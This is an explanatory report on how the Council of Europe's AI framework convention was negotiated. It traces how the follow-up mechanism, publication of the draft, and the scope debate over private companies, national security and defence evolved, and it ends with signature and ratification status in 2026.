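Chapter VII dealt with what would happen after states joined. Under Article 27, the Parties would meet as the "Consultation of the Parties" to discuss problems, propose amendments and give opinions on the treaty's meaning. The article gave them no power to investigate a government or hear complaints from individuals. In February, delegations proposed changes to the body's name, composition and functions. It became the "Conference of the Parties" and was also given the task of helping to settle disputes.

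In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* reported that governments still disagreed on how robust the follow-up should be and whether to involve outside experts. The finished treaty requires each Party to report on its implementation within two years of joining, a requirement that was in neither the January nor the July draft. It also allows the Conference to propose ways of bringing in expertise, but it still has no complaints procedure.

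Article 27(5) required Parties from outside the Council of Europe to help pay for the meetings. The Committee of Ministers would decide how, after consulting the country concerned. A country like Japan had no seat on that committee, so it could have been charged without its agreement. Delegations asked for clearer wording. The July draft required the country's agreement, and under the final treaty the Committee and the country set the contribution jointly.

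Article 28 called on the Parties to cooperate "to the fullest extent" and regularly share information about AI systems they considered a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government would decide for itself which systems posed such a risk, so it could withhold information about a sensitive system by not classifying it as risky. The February discussion of this article was mostly about attracting countries outside Europe. The finished treaty encourages Parties to help other states follow its terms and join, but asks them only to "co-operate" and to exchange information "as appropriate".

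Article 29 required every Party to have supervisory authorities that were independent, impartial and properly funded. They would oversee the rules on risk assessment in Articles 24 and 25. A country without an AI regulator might have had to create one or give an existing agency new powers. Delegations proposed changes to the authorities' functions and mandate.

The finished treaty instead requires "effective mechanisms" to oversee all the obligations, not only those on risk. It still requires independence, but the explanatory report accepts oversight by units within government bodies, which gives governments more freedom to supervise themselves.

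After the plenary had commented on the preamble and Chapter VII, the Drafting Group rewrote both. It told the Secretariat to send the new text to the plenary, with explanations, before the next meeting on 19–21 April. Schneider had promised the observers this procedure in January.

### The decision to publish

Under "any other business", the CAI instructed the Secretariat to publish the revised zero draft. It also required a notice saying that the Chair and the Secretariat had prepared the document and that it did not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations.

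This was a change from September, when some delegations had wanted to publish just a description of the draft, and only after agreeing on its main elements. At that time, the CAI only recirculated an older outline that delegations could share. Switzerland had asked in its written comments for the draft to be made public, according to Statewatch.

Although the CAI tightened confidentiality at this meeting, it also published its draft. The text was the Chair's proposal and did not show what any government had said or wanted, so publishing it did not expose the positions that Schneider was trying to protect. Publication also gave the public an official version when leaked documents were already circulating.

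The published draft was already out of date, however, because the Drafting Group had rewritten the preamble and the last two chapters during the plenary. Those changes stayed confidential, so people outside the CAI could not see the resulting text until July.

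## Whom and what should the treaty cover, and what did the United States and other observer states want?

The fourth plenary did not discuss whether governments would have to apply the treaty to private companies and to national security, the question that later divided them most. Article 4, on scope, was in Chapter I, which the CAI did not take up until April 2023.

### Article 4 in the two drafts

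The June 2022 version of Article 4 committed the Parties to applying the treaty to the design, development and application of AI systems throughout their lifecycle, whether a public or a private actor was responsible. It exempted only systems used for national defence. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, quotes the article in full in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Statewatch was therefore wrong to write that the June draft covered only the public sector.

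The mistake is understandable, because Article 6 and two of the three bans did apply only to public authorities. The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, ECRI, complained about the stricter rules for the public sector because it considered discrimination by private bodies just as common and harmful.

The revised draft kept the reference to public and private actors and the exception for defence, but it limited the treaty to AI systems used in a context that raised issues of human rights, democracy or the rule of law "as described in Articles 5 (a), 7 and 8 (a)". Those provisions deal with decisions by public authorities, with democratic institutions and the courts, and with goods and services in essential areas. For example, the June draft, as written, covered the AI opponents in a video game, but the revised draft would probably exclude them from the whole treaty, including its general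 principles.

The new test also depended on how someone used a system, which its developer might not know in advance. A company that sells a general-purpose language model cannot tell whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to assess asylum claims. The draft covered design and development but did not explain how a state should supervise them before anyone used the system.

### A hiring tool and a police camera

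Suppose a private company uses software to rank job applicants. Article 5(a) does not apply, because the company is neither a public authority nor acting for one, and Article 7 is about democratic institutions and justice. That leaves Article 8(a), which lists employment as an essential area but covers only the "provision of goods, facilities and services" in such areas. A recruitment agency provides a service, but an employer choosing its own staff arguably does not, because it supplies nothing to the applicants.

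The Chair presumably meant to include employers, since there would otherwise have been little reason to list employment. Still, the company could make an argument that was unavailable under the June draft. If that argument failed, the principles of equality and oversight would apply to the software, and a rejected applicant could ask for human review if the ranking had affected her human rights.

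Police might use facial recognition at a demonstration and justify it on grounds of national security. The treaty would still cover this surveillance, because Article 4(3) excludes defence but does not mention national security. Article 5(a) applies if the matches substantially inform police decisions about whom to stop. The police can still cite security as a justification, but under Article 5(b) they must show that the interference has a basis in law and is necessary for a legitimate public interest. Under Article 21, the law may restrict the right of the people scanned to be told about the surveillance.

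The case is harder if the army runs the cameras around a barracks and passes the matches to the police. Article 4(3) depends on the system's purpose, not its operator, and the draft does not define defence.

### Defence and security

Japan had raised this problem in its written comments. It called the scope "unclear and too broad" and asked how "national defense" differed from the wider term "national security". It also doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, since AI is generally dual-use, meaning the same technology can serve both purposes. The January revision narrowed the scope but resolved neither point about defence.

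The International Commission of Jurists wanted to delete the defence exception. It accepted that the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, but argued that human rights law still applies to defence. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the Convention did not apply in war. The Commission also noted that military technology often comes into civilian use later.

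This is a strong argument for leaving defence unmentioned, as the human rights convention does, but it was never likely to persuade governments, which could point to the statute. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI, accepted the exception for that reason and asked only that the Parties commit to preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons.

National security was more open to negotiation because the statute does not exclude it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented CINGO in the CAI, published a CINGO statement opposing a blanket exemption, and seven other observer organisations endorsed the statement. ECNL points out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. The Convention lets states restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO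 proposed either leaving national security out of the scope article, so that courts would weigh it case by case, or naming it as a ground for restrictions under the same conditions. The revised zero draft was already close to the first option.

The EU wanted a security exemption like the one in the AI Act. According to Hoxtell, the United States argued against one. US officials reasoned that without an exemption, a country such as China would have to accept limits on its security services' use of AI in order to join. They also thought states that respected human rights should not use security as an excuse for exceptions.

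The evidence about the US position is limited because Hoxtell relies on two anonymous interviewees, a government participant and a civil society representative, and the published drafts do not show who proposed which wording. But the interviewees came from different sides of the talks, which makes the account more credible.

### Private companies

The United States wanted the treaty to apply less broadly to companies than the EU did. The September 2022 compilation has no US submission (Japan's is the only one from an observer state), so evidence of the early US position has to come from other sources. Hoxtell's interviewees say the US made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including uses by private contractors working for public agencies. That position would have meant keeping something like Article 5 of the revised draft and dropping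 the part of Article 8 that dealt with the private sector.

The reasons were largely domestic. Congress had given the executive authority over federal agencies and their contractors but had not decided how to regulate AI companies in general, and US negotiators did not want to act before it did. They also wanted a treaty, which they saw as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US on this. Euractiv's June 2023 list of supporters has Israel instead of Japan.

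US politicians and companies disagreed about what their government should do. Seven members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging the US delegation to support a treaty covering both the public and private sectors (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2023). They reminded him that the Biden administration had called the AI companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

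Three industry groups wrote to Blinken on 24 January 2024 to argue against binding standards for private industry. SIIA (2024), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance noted that Congress had held dozens of hearings and that state legislatures were considering more than 170 AI bills. They objected to "relinquishing the US's regulatory authority to an unelected European body" and feared discrimination, because five of the six companies that the EU had designated as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act were American and none was European.

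The argument about discrimination rests on confusing the Council of Europe with the EU, which wrote the Digital Markets Act. The treaty also would not have given the Council of Europe any power over American companies, since it binds only states. The objection about timing is better, because ratifying a treaty with private-sector duties would have committed the United States to regulating companies before its lawmakers had settled on an approach.

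In its 2022 comments, however, Microsoft welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between the rules for the two sectors. Hoxtell found that companies said relatively little in the negotiations because US companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

The Commission argued that leaving out companies would undermine the treaty, since AI could harm people's rights whoever used it. Civil society organisations said most of the risks came from the private sector. Switzerland took a middle position in its 2022 comments. It wanted the treaty to recognise that public and private actors have different responsibilities and, where appropriate, to set specific requirements for governments. The separate chapters in the revised draft follow a similar approach, although the comments do not show that Switzerland influenced them.

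The EU had less to lose from a compromise than it implied. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and five other member states among the states that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. The AI Act would regulate companies in their countries whatever the treaty required, so a weaker treaty would mainly affect people elsewhere.

### From Article 4 to Article 3

The CAI's Bureau met in Paris on 2 March 2023, a month after the plenary. The Council of Europe's *4th Bureau Meeting* (2023) records that members discussed having briefing papers prepared on difficult issues, including how the treaty's scope related to national security and military matters. They decided that the April plenary should deal with Chapters IV and V first and Chapter I last.

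At that plenary, from 19 to 21 April, delegations proposed changes to Article 4 and discussed the private sector, national defence and national security. The Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023) does not report which government took which side. The Drafting Group then rewrote the chapter in closed session.

Euractiv reported in early June that the United States had presented a new proposal at the plenary the week before. Under the proposal, the treaty would automatically cover only AI systems used by a state or on its behalf. Each country could declare, when it joined or later, how far it would extend the treaty to anyone else. Negotiators called this an opt-in. The EU preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a country declared otherwise. Both approaches could lead to the same result for a given country, but under an opt-out a government would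 have to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

On 4 July, civil society organisations wrote to the Chair and the Secretariat asking for an instrument that applied across sectors and had no blanket exemptions for defence or security, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The Council of Europe's draft of 7 July partly met this request. It applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it did not distinguish between public and private actors. It had no separate exclusion for defence, but it listed national security and defence among the grounds on which states could restrict the treaty's principles, if domestic law and their international obligations already allowed this.

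That was not a defeat for the United States, however, because the scope article was the Chair's proposal and the CAI had not yet discussed it. By December the disagreement was back in the text, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains three options on private actors. Option A covers everyone. Option B applies fully to public authorities and those acting for them, but only requires states to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C also covers everyone, but lets states deal with private-sector risks "progressively".

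The same draft has four versions of a national security clause. Some would exempt security activities if they complied with international law. Another would protect a state's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", which would leave the judgement largely to that state. The last would allow restrictions only where the AI activities were necessary for essential security interests, so it was the closest to what CINGO had asked for.

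The CAI settled these points in Article 3 of the finished treaty during the final round of talks, which ended in March 2024.

| Version | Private actors | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered | Not exempt | Excluded |
| January 2023 | Covered in certain contexts | Not exempt | Excluded |
| July 2023 | Covered without separate mention | Ground for restrictions | Ground for restrictions |
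| December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Exclusion proposed |
| Finished treaty | Each Party chooses how to address the risks | Exempt | Excluded |

Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) also requires Parties to "address risks and impacts" from other private actors in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each Party must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking other appropriate measures. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing this requirement.

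Hoxtell describes the outcome as an opt-in and concludes that the treaty exempts most private-sector activity. That is a fair description of the detailed obligations, but it goes too far for the article as a whole, because a Party must address private-sector risks even though it may choose how. However, Article 3 sets no minimum for the "other appropriate measures", so a government that wanted to do very little could probably defend its choice.

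The national security clause exempts activities to protect a state's security interests, "with the understanding" that these comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell reports this wording as a success for civil society, but it was a modest one because similar language was already in the December options. Two of those options made compliance with international law a condition of the exemption with the word "if". A government can more easily treat an understanding than a condition as a statement of good intentions.

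The outcome for the rejected job applicant now depends on her country's declaration, while the demonstrators' case depends on whether the police can show that the surveillance protected national security and not just public order. If they can, the state does not have to apply the treaty, although a European government would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

Article 3 also leaves out most research and development. The July 2023 draft was the first to include such an exemption, but it still covered testing that could interfere with people's rights. Civil society organisations wanted the treaty to cover early research, because a harmful system might otherwise escape scrutiny until it was finished. Governments worried about innovation and argued that the risks arose mainly when people used the systems.

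### Signatures and ratifications in late 2026

The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026. Of the six non-member states on the CAI's attendance list in September 2022, only Mexico and the Holy See have not signed.

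The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* also covers the ratification.

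Its ratification counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from member states. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April 2027 because of the three-month wait.

The delay also affects countries that took no part in the negotiations. According to the Council of Europe's treaty office, they cannot join until the treaty is in force. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea, among others, have shown interest in becoming observers.

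Only three signatories have made declarations about private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them. The others can wait until they ratify to make a declaration, so it is too early to tell how many will follow Norway.

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on 5 September 2024, the first day it was open for signature, but has neither ratified it nor made a declaration. Hoxtell considered ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who revoked the executive order on AI that had made the public-sector obligations easy for the United States to accept.
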